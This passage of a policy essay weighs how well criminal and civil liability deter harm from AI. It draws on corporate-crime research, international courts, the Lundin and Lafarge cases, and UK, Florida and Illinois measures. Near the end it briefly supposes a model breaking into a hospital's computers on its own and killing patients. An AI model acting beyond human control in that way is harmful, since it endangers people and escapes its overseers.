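For companies that deploy AI, research on corporate crime is a better test than research on warlords. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) collected studies of how laws, regulators and punishments affected offences such as pollution, price-fixing and safety breaches. It grouped the results by type of measure and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. Punishing companies or their managers had no consistent effect. Combinations of different measures did better,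 but their average correlation with less offending by companies was only 0.114, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only type of measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and it did not do so in every kind of study. Combined measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The paper recommends combining other interventions with regular inspections that also teach an industry how to comply.

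3ie, an organisation that grades research for development agencies, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's evidence website, rates the whole practice "Ineffective" in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. It based that rating on three results for companies, on laws, regulatory policies and punishments, and left out the more favourable one on combinations. A later handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), concludes that new laws do nothing by themselves and that fines work only when they are very high, and then only briefly.

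These findings weaken the argument from war crimes. The companies in these studies had assets and reputations to lose, and national courts could reach them, but punishment still didn't reliably deter them. The data may also understate deterrence, because an agency that inspects more factories will find more violations even if companies are behaving better. ICC investigations can uncover additional killings in the same way.

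Workplace accidents are closer still to most AI harms, because employers seldom want their workers hurt. The Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) reports strong evidence that inspections leading to a citation or penalty reduce injuries, while the mere chance of an inspection is less effective. The full review, *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016), covered 43 studies. However, in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) considered the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence low or very low in quality.

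If the more optimistic reading is right, employers respond mainly after an inspector visits them. Dancy's results for the ICC look similar: its investigations were associated with fewer deaths in the country under investigation but not elsewhere. AI companies might therefore respond much more to being sued themselves than to a statute or a lawsuit against a rival.

### A careless hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest scans, then saves money by telling its radiologists to stop checking the results. Each year, checking would cost $400,000 and prevent ten injuries that would each cost a patient $200,000. The checks are worthwhile because they would prevent $2 million of harm a year.

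If every injured patient won full compensation, the hospital would restore the checks. But van Rooij and Brownlee cite research showing that only 2% to 3% of patients injured by medical negligence file a claim, and that about half of those claimants receive money. Even if 3% file, the hospital would expect to pay only $30,000 a year, so dropping the checks is profitable. To make it unprofitable, courts would have to award more than 13 times the actual harm, or the share of injured patients who receive compensation would have to rise from 1.5% to 20%.

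This may explain why most studies of limits on malpractice damages found no decline in the quality of care. When so few injured patients are paid, cutting the payments changes little. These studies don't show that paying many more patients would also have little effect.

AI could make such claims easier or harder to bring. The system can log every scan, so an investigator could compare its readings with later diagnoses and find the injured patients. But the hospital knows this too, and may have a reason to hide the results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and bury an investigation's findings because they could prove negligence. Liability may also fall on the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the human who approves the last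 step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty component is not. In this case, that human might be an overworked doctor who signs the reports.

Evidence from international courts offers little guidance on a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because the hospital doesn't want to harm anyone and isn't fighting for survival. Evidence on workplace inspections is much more useful, because an inspector can ask, before anyone is hurt, who checks the scans.

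### An army that chooses targets by computer

An army fighting a militia uses software to pick out likely fighters from phone records, then bombs the homes of the people it flags. The region has a million adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else, but that amounts to 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half of the people on the list are civilians.

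For military uses of AI, the evidence from international courts applies almost directly, because the defendants would be commanders at war. The courts' weaknesses would carry over too. If the army belongs to a powerful state, nobody is likely to arrest its generals, and that state's own courts seldom let foreign victims sue over a bombing.

The software also complicates the question of intent. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so an unexpected malfunction is not a war crime. But the statute treats a person as intending a result if he knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who has seen the figures above could hardly claim that he did not expect the civilian deaths. Commanders therefore have a reason not to ask for such figures, because they have a better defence if they never saw them.

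In one respect, such software could help a court deter harm to civilians. McAllister argued that threatening leaders protects civilians only if the leaders control their forces. A general who fears prosecution can change the software's cut-off for the whole army in an afternoon, and there is a record of the settings. But deterrence still depends on his having a reason to fear prosecution, or allies who would withdraw their support.

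### A developer afraid of losing a race

The resemblance to a leader fighting for survival is strongest when a developer believes that a rival is about to overtake it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. In the simplest version, only the first to deploy wins the prize, but a catastrophe would harm both equally. Their expected payoffs are

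first to deploy: πV − I − (1 − π)D

the other: −(1 − π)D

where V is the prize, π the chance that deployment is safe, I the cost of deploying and D the loss that each suffers in a catastrophe. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to which position is better. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible D may be.

Liability that falls only on the first deployer breaks this symmetry. If that deployer has to pay L when deployment turns out unsafe, its payoff falls by (1 − π)L and its rival's does not change. The table uses invented figures, with a 90% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 9 and a catastrophe that costs each side 200.

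| Liability | Going first for a prize of 20 | Going first for a prize of 50 | Letting the rival go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 16 | −20 |
| 100 | −21 | 6 | −20 |
| 400 | −51 | −24 | −20 |

Without liability, the developer goes first for a prize of 20 even though it expects to lose 11, because it would lose 20 by waiting. A liability of 100 is enough to make it wait. For a prize of 50, any liability above 360 is enough. Tan's general solution is a liability of twice the loss that one side suffers in a catastrophe, or 400 here. At that level, the developer goes first only if the expected prize outweighs the cost of deploying and the expected harm to both sides. He acknowledges that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin, and that a developer might rationally forfeit a large amount to win total dominance.

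Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. His formula, however, charges the liability only with probability 1 − π. If the penalty for skipping the certificate were certain, a deposit of 37 would be enough to make the developer wait for a prize of 50. This strongly supports penalising developers for skipping the test rather than for a later disaster, and it is consistent with the research on inspections.

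The model assumes that coming second is worth nothing and that waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. Today several developers sell competing AI systems, so second place is worth a good deal. If the race is closer to an ordinary market, a modest liability could be a much stronger deterrent than in the model. Within one country it would also apply to every competitor, so a developer that paused for more tests would have less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one.

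Overconfidence could undo some of this. In another version of Tan's model, a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival becomes more eager to go first as the possible catastrophe grows. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that liability law may similarly leave the market to companies that wrongly believe their models are safe.

An indicted president may see no benefit in restraint, because he faces prison for past crimes if he loses power. A developer that falls behind in the AI race does not become liable as a result, and it can still avoid liability by testing properly. It therefore still has a reason to take care, although the race increases what it could gain from recklessness.

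### Pearce's proposal for a moratorium

A developer may fear a rival in a country where the liability does not apply. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, considers a treaty that would stop developers from building dangerously powerful AI, for example by capping the computing power they may use. He worries about a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does the forbidden work in one country and profits from it in another. He thinks the treaty's designers should study the ICC as well as the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, because most AI developers are private companies.

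He suggests borrowing the principle of complementarity, under which national authorities would act first. He also recommends studying Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which sets out how states must cooperate with the court, since data centres, staff and companies may all be in different countries. He wants the treaty's supporters to learn from the court's disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

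Pearce's proposal is about how to design an institution, so most of the objections to the argument from war crimes do not undermine it. He does not claim that the ICC deters well, and he thinks states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He also concedes that the ICC tries only individuals, while a treaty would mostly need to control companies.

In one way, the evidence from international criminal courts applies better to a treaty moratorium on training very large AI models than to ordinary AI liability. Training such a model is a deliberate act, so a developer could choose not to break the treaty. But the gain from breaking it might be huge, and governments might want their own companies to win.

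ICC investigations did seem to increase national trials, but mostly of low-level agents. This is a serious problem for applying complementarity to AI, because a government that regards its leading developer as a strategic asset could hold a token inquiry to protect it. Part 9 has a similar weakness. Mongolia and Hungary were bound by it when they hosted Putin and Netanyahu, but neither country arrested its visitor. A treaty that copied these rules would need a penalty for governments that ignore them, such as losing access to advanced chips.

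## Personal liability for AI executives and engineers

A company that broke a treaty on AI could lose its chips or its money, but it could not be imprisoned. Personal liability exposes the people who make the company's decisions to punishment, and their interests often differ from those of its shareholders.

Suppose a risky release would earn a developer $40 million, with a 30% chance of a $200 million fine. The expected fine is $60 million, so the release has an expected loss of $20 million and the shareholders would do better to wait. But the executive in charge owns only 0.5% of the company, so her share of that loss is $100,000. She will get a $2 million bonus if the model ships this year, so she ships it. If a conviction would be as bad for her as losing $10 million, the chance of conviction would have to exceed 19% to change her mind, and few white-collar offences carry a risk that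 high.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

A criminal case against an individual usually requires an act, a mental state and a link between the act and the harm. Failing to act can count as an act if the person had a duty to act.

Lawyers rank mental states by how blameworthy they are. A person acts with purpose if she wants the harm, and with knowledge if she is practically certain it will happen. She is reckless if she sees a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Arden's vice-president, who released the pharmacy chatbot although her engineers had recorded its errors in a test report, was probably reckless. If she had never opened the report, she would have been negligent at most, and few serious crimes can be committed negligently.

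An individual's link to the harm is difficult to prove because so many people build and run an AI system. Coco (2026) discusses this "problem of many hands" in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. Programmers, managers, buyers and operators may each contribute a little, and none of them may have foreseen the result. The law has several ways of holding people responsible for harm that someone else directly caused.

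One route to personal liability is aiding and abetting. An engineer might maintain face-recognition software for a police force, knowing that the police use it to find and jail members of a religious minority, without arresting anyone herself. According to Coco, the Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a person's help had a substantial effect on the crime, even if the help came from far away and long before. The helper only had to know that they were assisting a crime. The Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so an engineer who only wants her salary might escape liability. However, the statute also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends, so she might still be liable.

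Command responsibility, under which a general can be convicted for his troops' crimes, also applies to civilian superiors. Suppose the head of a private security firm learns that his analysts are using an AI system to choose opponents of the government for a militia to abduct, and he does nothing. He is liable if he had effective control over the analysts. But the Rome Statute's "should have known" test applies only to military commanders. Civilian superiors, including most AI executives, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them, so an executive who was merely inattentive would not be liable under this doctrine.

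The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which American courts developed for food and drug law, can make inattentive executives criminally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to others, but he was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. His only defense would have been that he was powerless to do so.

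The doctrine could already apply to some AI, such as software that reads chest scans, which is usually a medical device under the same statute. If its maker shipped an update without the required regulatory clearance, the company's president could face up to a year in prison even if they had never heard of the update. Prison sentences are rare, though two egg company executives each received three months after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. No equivalent rule covers general-purpose chatbots.

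### AI in war crimes

Coco applies the existing international law to four invented cases. The table gives the most likely basis for a conviction in each.

| What the person does | Basis | What the case depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and shelters | Committing the crime directly | Whether corrupting data counts as an "attack" |
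| A general lets an autonomous weapon run in a city despite its past errors, and it destroys a school | Committing the crime directly | Whether recklessness is enough |
| An engineer at a spy agency designs a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against a minority, and riots follow | Instigation | Whether the posts influenced the rioters |
| An intelligence officer oversees software that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government detains them | Aiding and abetting | Whether knowledge is enough without purpose |

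The general's case most closely resembles a reckless product release. For the crime of attacking civilians, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness, meaning that the attacker knew civilians might die and accepted that risk. The ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, so the same general could be convicted in one court and acquitted in the other. Under either standard, a developer who tested the weapon too little would probably escape liability, because international law does not generally treat negligence as a war crime.

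Coco also identifies a gap that more autonomous systems will widen. Instigating and aiding are ways of taking part in someone else's crime, so if a weapon kills civilians on its own and no human had a guilty mind, there is no crime to instigate or aid. The gap doesn't affect the last two cases, because the rioters and the jailers are human.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) focuses on software that recommends targets to people. Its main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The paper cites press reports that analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly checking that it belonged to a man, although the system was wrong about one time in ten. Israel's military says its rules require analysts to check targets independently. Scharf and Bazzy think punishing only the analysts would leave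 the people who designed such a procedure unpunished.

One proposal would treat the software as a "digital subordinate" that commanders must monitor as they monitor soldiers. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too. The same proposal would also treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that anyone who knowingly contributed to a dangerous system could be an accessory to the resulting crime.

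Strict liability would be simpler, since prosecutors would not have to prove any mental state. Scharf and Bazzy reject it because international crimes carry heavy moral condemnation, which is hard to justify without fault. They add that the Rome Statute would need amending, that states are unwilling to accept new restrictions on their armies, and that reopening the treaties could weaken the protections they already contain. Other scholars have tried to base strict liability on a doctrine from the Yugoslav tribunal that holds members of a criminal plan responsible for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine still requires foreseeability, that the ICC has never used it, and that the court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to use it.

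These objections to strict liability are convincing for crimes that can bring decades in prison, but weaker for an offence like the one in *Park*, where the fine was $250.

The alternative they prefer has a weakness. It relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 for supplying weapons for an attack on a village, knowing what the attackers planned. Those attackers were people who meant to commit crimes, whereas in the hard AI case possibly nobody meant to kill a civilian. Coco doubts that software can be a subordinate at all, because controlling a weapon is different from controlling people, and the Rome Statute's rule on group crimes refers to a "group of persons".

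Scharf and Bazzy also argue that accessory liability would stop people from staying ignorant of how their systems work. But if the law punishes only knowing contributions, defendants can still rely on their ignorance. The argument works only if "should have known" is enough for liability, which goes further than Katanga's conviction did. The duty to seek information under command responsibility addresses the problem better, at least for soldiers.

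### The Lundin trial

The most important current test of how far executives can be complicit in war crimes is the Swedish case against Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter. They helped to run Lundin Oil, which explored for oil in what is now South Sudan during Sudan's civil war. In 2021, prosecutors charged them with complicity in war crimes between 1999 and 2003. The prosecutors allege that the company asked Sudan's government to make the army responsible for security around its exploration area, and that the two men knew, or did not care, that the army and its militias would attack civilians to take control of the land. Both men deny the charges.

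The Lundin trial lasted 243 days (Stenlund, 2026, *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*). Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, calls it the most extensive criminal trial in Swedish history and puts the defence lawyers' bill at up to 800 million kronor, or tens of millions of dollars. In October 2026, the judges postponed their verdict from 3 December to 17 February 2027 because they were still writing it (Stockholms tingsrätt, 2026, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*). One defence lawyer said that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson, 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*).

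The result may depend on the mental state that the law requires. Swedish law can treat indifference to a crime as a form of intent. In 2009 an American appeals court threw out a civil claim against Talisman, a Canadian company that had also drilled for oil in Sudan, because the victims could not show that it had acted with the purpose of helping the government's crimes. An AI company that sells targeting software to an abusive army would normally want the contract rather than the killings, so a purpose test would protect its executives, but an indifference test might not.

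Both defendants appeared in court, but the verdict will come almost 24 years after the last of the alleged crimes, and the losing side can appeal. An acquittal could mean that the executives acted lawfully, or only that evidence from a distant war had become too weak. So far, the case gives an AI executive deciding on a contract this year reason to expect a long and expensive trial, but not prison.

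### New British offences

The UK Parliament has passed personal penalties for technology executives, though on a narrower subject than AI safety. In February 2026 the government said platforms would have 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent or face fines of up to 10% of their revenue. In April it added the threat of prison for senior executives, according to The Star's *UK threatens tech bosses with jail* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April and that this part of it took effect on 29 June.

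The text is milder than the announcement. If a platform misses the 48-hour deadline, Ofcom, the communications regulator, first has to investigate and issue a formal decision telling the company what to do. The crime is failing to comply with that decision without a reasonable excuse, not missing the deadline. Ofcom normally issues the decision to the company, and the company's officers become liable if they agreed to the failure, knowingly ignored it or caused it by neglect.

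A manager who receives Ofcom's order can easily avoid prison by obeying it, so the offence encourages compliance at that stage. Until then, she faces little personal risk, and only the company's possible fine gives her much reason to deal promptly with victims' reports, even if there are a thousand of them.

The other weakness is that punishment is uncertain. New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects faster compliance but notes that many decision-makers live outside Britain. Prosecutors would then need another country to hand over an executive of one of its most valuable companies. An executive in California would probably lose little more than the ability to visit London, much as an ICC warrant mainly limits where a president can travel. Most companies will still obey, because they want to keep their British business.

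Another offence in the same Act applies to AI engineers directly. Since 29 June it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors need only prove that a reasonable person would think the maker intended the tool for this use. A maker has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to stop people creating such images without consent. Directors are liable if they consented or connived.

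An engineer who retrains an image model to undress people in photographs clearly commits this offence. The developer of the original general-purpose model probably doesn't, because a reasonable person would not say it was made for that purpose. The offence therefore applies mostly to small specialist toolmakers, who may be harder to find than large companies but have fewer lawyers to defend them.

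### The rejected chatbot offence

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, made a much broader proposal to criminalise the supply of certain unsafe chatbots. The Lords voted for it on 18 March 2026. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that for adults the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security. For under-18s it also covered material such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. The maximum sentence was five years. One of her supporters said in the debate that the amendments would make senior technology executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

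The House of Commons rejected the proposal in April. On 16 April the Lords decided by 121 votes to 115 not to insist on it, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. The minister said the government shared Kidron's aims but disagreed about what would be effective and enforceable. The government instead promised a report by the end of the year, which Kidron called "process, not action". The Act does let ministers bring chatbots under the existing online safety rules later.

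The amendments' proposed offence of supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment was worth keeping. It would have applied before anyone was hurt, so a prosecutor would not have needed to trace a particular death to a particular conversation. An executive could have avoided it by having the assessment done. In Tan's model of an AI race, a penalty for skipping the test also worked better than one that applies only after a disaster.

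The offence of supplying a chatbot that produces dangerous content was harder to justify. A developer cannot guarantee that a chatbot used by millions will never produce such content. If one bad answer in ten million were enough for a conviction, no amount of care would protect an executive. Prosecutors would then have to choose which executives to charge, and they would probably choose those whose chatbots had been in the news.

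### Florida and OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has opened a criminal inquiry and is looking for evidence against people at OpenAI. The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had allegedly asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. Uthmeier has said that a person who gave those answers would face a murder charge. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes the separate civil suit he later filed against OpenAI, on 1 June 2026.

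At a press conference on 8 September, Florida's attorney general said investigators were examining what executives knew about ChatGPT's behaviour, what they intended by its design and how involved they were. FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that he expected to issue more subpoenas soon. He announced no charges. The bill he proposed that day would punish companies but not their managers.

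A murder case against an executive would be very weak on the facts made public so far. Florida law treats a helper as a party to a murder only if the helper intended the crime to happen. The executives presumably did not know that the gunman existed. They may have known that some users ask chatbots about violence, but only as a general risk, as a gun dealer knows that some customers will kill. Evidence that managers had rejected a specific safeguard against such conversations might support a lesser charge based on recklessness.

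The table shows how well each measure meets the four conditions that mattered for the international courts. All of the measures are too new to have much of a record.

| Measure | Certainty | Selectivity | Delay | Avoidability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an Ofcom order on intimate images | Low for executives abroad | Ofcom decides whom to investigate | Long after the first image, short after the order | Very high |
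| Making tools for fake intimate images | Unclear, since makers can hide | Mostly small toolmakers | Probably short | High |
| Supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment (rejected) | Potentially high | Could cover every supplier | Short | Very high |
| Supplying a chatbot that produces banned content (rejected) | Low for any one answer | Likely to follow the news | Long | Low |
| Florida's inquiry into OpenAI | Very low for executives | One company so far | Probably years | Low for past decisions |

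### Do managers behave better when they pay themselves?

Van Rooij and Brownlee's survey linked directors' liability insurance with greater risk-taking, but nineteenth-century bankers provide a cleaner test. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880 in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). A banker who ran up debts could lose property his wife had brought into the marriage, unless they had married after new marital property laws protected it. Two bankers running similar banks could therefore have quite different amounts at stake.

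Banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to keep bad loans going and to break lending rules, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Recently married men may be younger and bolder, which could explain some of this. But age does not easily explain why the difference was greatest among bankers with wealthy wives, whom the new laws protected most.

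This is good evidence that managers take fewer risks when their own money is at stake, but weaker evidence that the threat of prison has the same effect. Creditors did not have to prove what a banker knew, and his loss followed fairly predictably if the bank failed. Prosecutors must prove a mental state beyond reasonable doubt, and they usually do not bring charges. For AI executives, the closest equivalent to the bankers' liability would be to withhold part of their pay for several years and cancel it if the company had skipped its safety tests.

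Britain's rules for senior bank managers, in force since 2016, show how personal penalties for a software failure might work. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system that broke down, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to check that a supplier was ready. The bank had already paid £48.65 million. The regulator did not have to show that Abarca wanted or expected the failure, and there was no dispute about whose job it had been to check.

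### Scapegoats, secrets and overcaution

Without a list like TSB's, prosecutors tend to pursue whoever left the clearest evidence. In a software company that is often an engineer, because the records show who wrote each change to the code, while executives may make decisions in meetings. Offences based on knowledge make this worse, because the Arden engineer who found and recorded the chatbot's errors knew more than a chief executive who never read the report. If the engineer kept working on the product, she might look guiltier than the executive.

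The *Park* approach avoids this by basing liability on who had the authority to fix the problem. It can be unfair in the other direction, since it may punish a manager who took sensible precautions but was let down by someone she had good reason to trust. That seems tolerable if the penalty is a modest fine or lost pay, but not if it is years in prison.

A more serious objection is that personal liability can encourage secrecy, which can make AI more dangerous. People who fear prosecution write less down and ask their engineers fewer questions, and they may refuse to talk after an accident. In the United States, individuals have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves but companies do not, so threatening managers personally can make it harder for investigators to find out what went wrong. American aviation addresses this by offering some protection from penalties to pilots who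 promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. An AI law could similarly protect engineers who report faults, while punishing anyone who deletes a test result or lies to a regulator.

The harm from overcaution depends on what an executive gives up by being careful. Under the intimate-image rules, a platform that fears prosecution will take down some lawful pictures without checking them properly, which is a real but limited harm. An executive who risked prison for every wrong medical answer might remove health advice from a chatbot, including answers that would have sent people to a doctor in time. In New England, Koudijs and his co-authors found no evidence that limiting bankers' liability had increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the stricter rules had apparently not held back much investment. Banks in the 1870s are a distant comparison, but they give some reason to doubt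 that personal liability must greatly reduce useful business when it is financial and managers know how to avoid it.

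## Corporate liability for AI developers and deployers

Most proposals for AI liability would make the company pay, whereas New England's bankers paid from their own household assets when their banks failed. International criminal courts offer almost no evidence on how well company liability works, because the ICC can try only individuals.

### Companies and international crimes

An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted thirteen managers of the chemical company IG Farben of enslavement or plunder, but the judges noted that the company itself was not a defendant. Fifty years later, while states were negotiating the Rome Statute, France proposed that the ICC should be able to try companies. Under the proposal, as Stahn describes it in *Liberals vs. Romantics*, the judges could convict a company only if they had already convicted a person who controlled it and who had acted on its behalf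 and with its explicit consent. France mainly wanted victims to be able to claim compensation from the company.

Some delegations objected that all criminal responsibility must trace back to individuals. Others thought the proposal too weak, because a company can do wrong without any one manager being guilty. According to *Corporate Accountability for Severe and Systematic Human Rights Violations*, negotiators also ran short of time, and many states had no criminal law for companies. This was a serious problem for complementarity, because a state without such law could not keep a case against a company out of the ICC by prosecuting it at home.

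The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court that tried suspects in the killing of a former prime minister, has since gone further. It prosecuted two media companies for contempt after they revealed details of supposed secret witnesses. Its appeal judges ruled in October 2014 that it could try companies. The tribunal acquitted the broadcaster, New TV, but in 2016 convicted the newspaper publisher, Akhbar Beirut, and fined it €6,000.

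The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would let a planned African court try companies for international crimes. Under its Article 46C, a company can know something even if the information is divided among its staff. This rule would apply well to software companies. Suppose one Arden engineer knows the chatbot gives wrong answers about medicines, and an Arden salesman knows that Millbrook has dropped its pharmacists, but nobody knows both facts. Arden could not be found guilty under the French proposal, because no individual would be guilty, but under the Malabo rule it could be treated as knowing both facts. A wrong answer about ibuprofen would still not be an international crime. Fifteen states had signed the protocol by October 2024, but too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

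The most important conviction of a company came from a national court. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the French cement maker Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. Lafarge had kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war and paid nearly €5.6 million to jihadist groups and intermediaries in 2013 and 2014, according to Dawn's *French court jails cement firm’s ex-CEO over IS ‘funding’*. JusticeInfo (2026) reports that no company had been convicted for such acts before, and that the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison.

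Lafarge's own fine was €1.125 million, about a fifth of what it had paid the armed groups. This was the maximum available, according to Impunity Watch's *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. Lafarge also shares a customs fine of €4.57 million with four executives. In the United States, it had pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay $778 million, about 120 times what it had paid the groups. A manager comparing these penalties would worry about prosecution in the United States and prison in France, but hardly at all about the French fine.

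Lafarge also faces a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity. France's highest court ruled in 2021 that companies can be accomplices to such crimes (Verfassungsblog, 2026), and confirmed the charge in January 2024. The charge requires a separate trial before a different kind of court. Former employees and two campaign groups filed their complaint in November 2016, so even the simpler terrorism case took more than nine years to reach a verdict.

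*Corporate Accountability* argues that the ICC should try companies because a conviction condemns them, whereas they may treat damages as a cost of doing business and pass them on to customers. Its main example is the American law against bribing foreign officials, which it credits with making bribery unacceptable inside companies. But that law also brought large fines and prison sentences, so the example can't show what condemnation achieves on its own. Lafarge's criminal fine in France looks more like a business cost than most civil damages would.

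### Seven designs

The table compares the main AI liability designs, along with one Illinois law that imposes duties before any harm occurs.

| Design | Who would pay | What the other side must prove | Harm needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | Developers of the largest models | That the model caused the harm | A catastrophe | Model bill, July 2026 |
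| Future of Life Institute, product liability | Developers, sometimes distributors and deployers | A defect that caused the harm | Any that state product law covers | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, unless they meet its conditions | Intent or recklessness, if they do | A catastrophe | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Developers and large chatbot providers | A broken duty, or harm to a child | None for some duties | In committee in May 2026 |
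| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | A broken duty | None | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| Florida's corporate crime | Owners, controllers and distributors of AI | Unknown | A crime | No bill text at its September launch |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | A defect that caused the harm | Injury, or damage to property or data | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |

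The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wrote two bills for state legislatures to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out the strict liability version, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It adds up harm over any twelve months, so a model that caused ten deaths a month would reach the threshold in ten months.

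The bill would address several of the obstacles victims face. If developers had built on one another's work, victims could collect full damages from any of them, which helps when one is bankrupt. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving versions that others had altered. Contracts that shift liability to customers would be void.

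The bill exempts deployers because they have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, but they often control the safeguards around it. Millbrook, for example, could have kept its pharmacists. Negligence law would still apply to Millbrook, since the bill adds to existing claims without replacing them. The 10²⁶ threshold is a weaker part of the bill, because it misses dangerous models trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

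The second bill, outlined in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would do more for the customer in hospital. It would settle whether a large AI model is a product, and would direct judges to consider testing, safety protocols and means of human control when deciding whether a model is defective. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The outline says that only developers would be liable, but also that distributors and deployers could owe a share, so Millbrook's position is unclear.

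Another Illinois proposal, *SB3502*, is more precise about deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it intentionally misused the product contrary to the warranty and this caused the harm. Millbrook did not change the chatbot, so it would not be liable as a developer under this rule unless Arden's warranty required it to keep the pharmacists.

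### Illinois and the shield for developers

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's tests. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage. They must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

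The bill's conditions for the shield are weaker than they first appear. The developer has to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so it would keep the shield even if it stopped monitoring the model the day after release. The bill lists topics that the protocol must cover but sets no standard for how good the precautions must be. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

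Suppose a careless developer's model breaks into a hospital's computers on its own and 99 patients die. Their families could sue for negligence. If 100 died, the shield would apply and the families would get nothing. Under the strict liability bill, the developer's liability would instead increase at 100 deaths.

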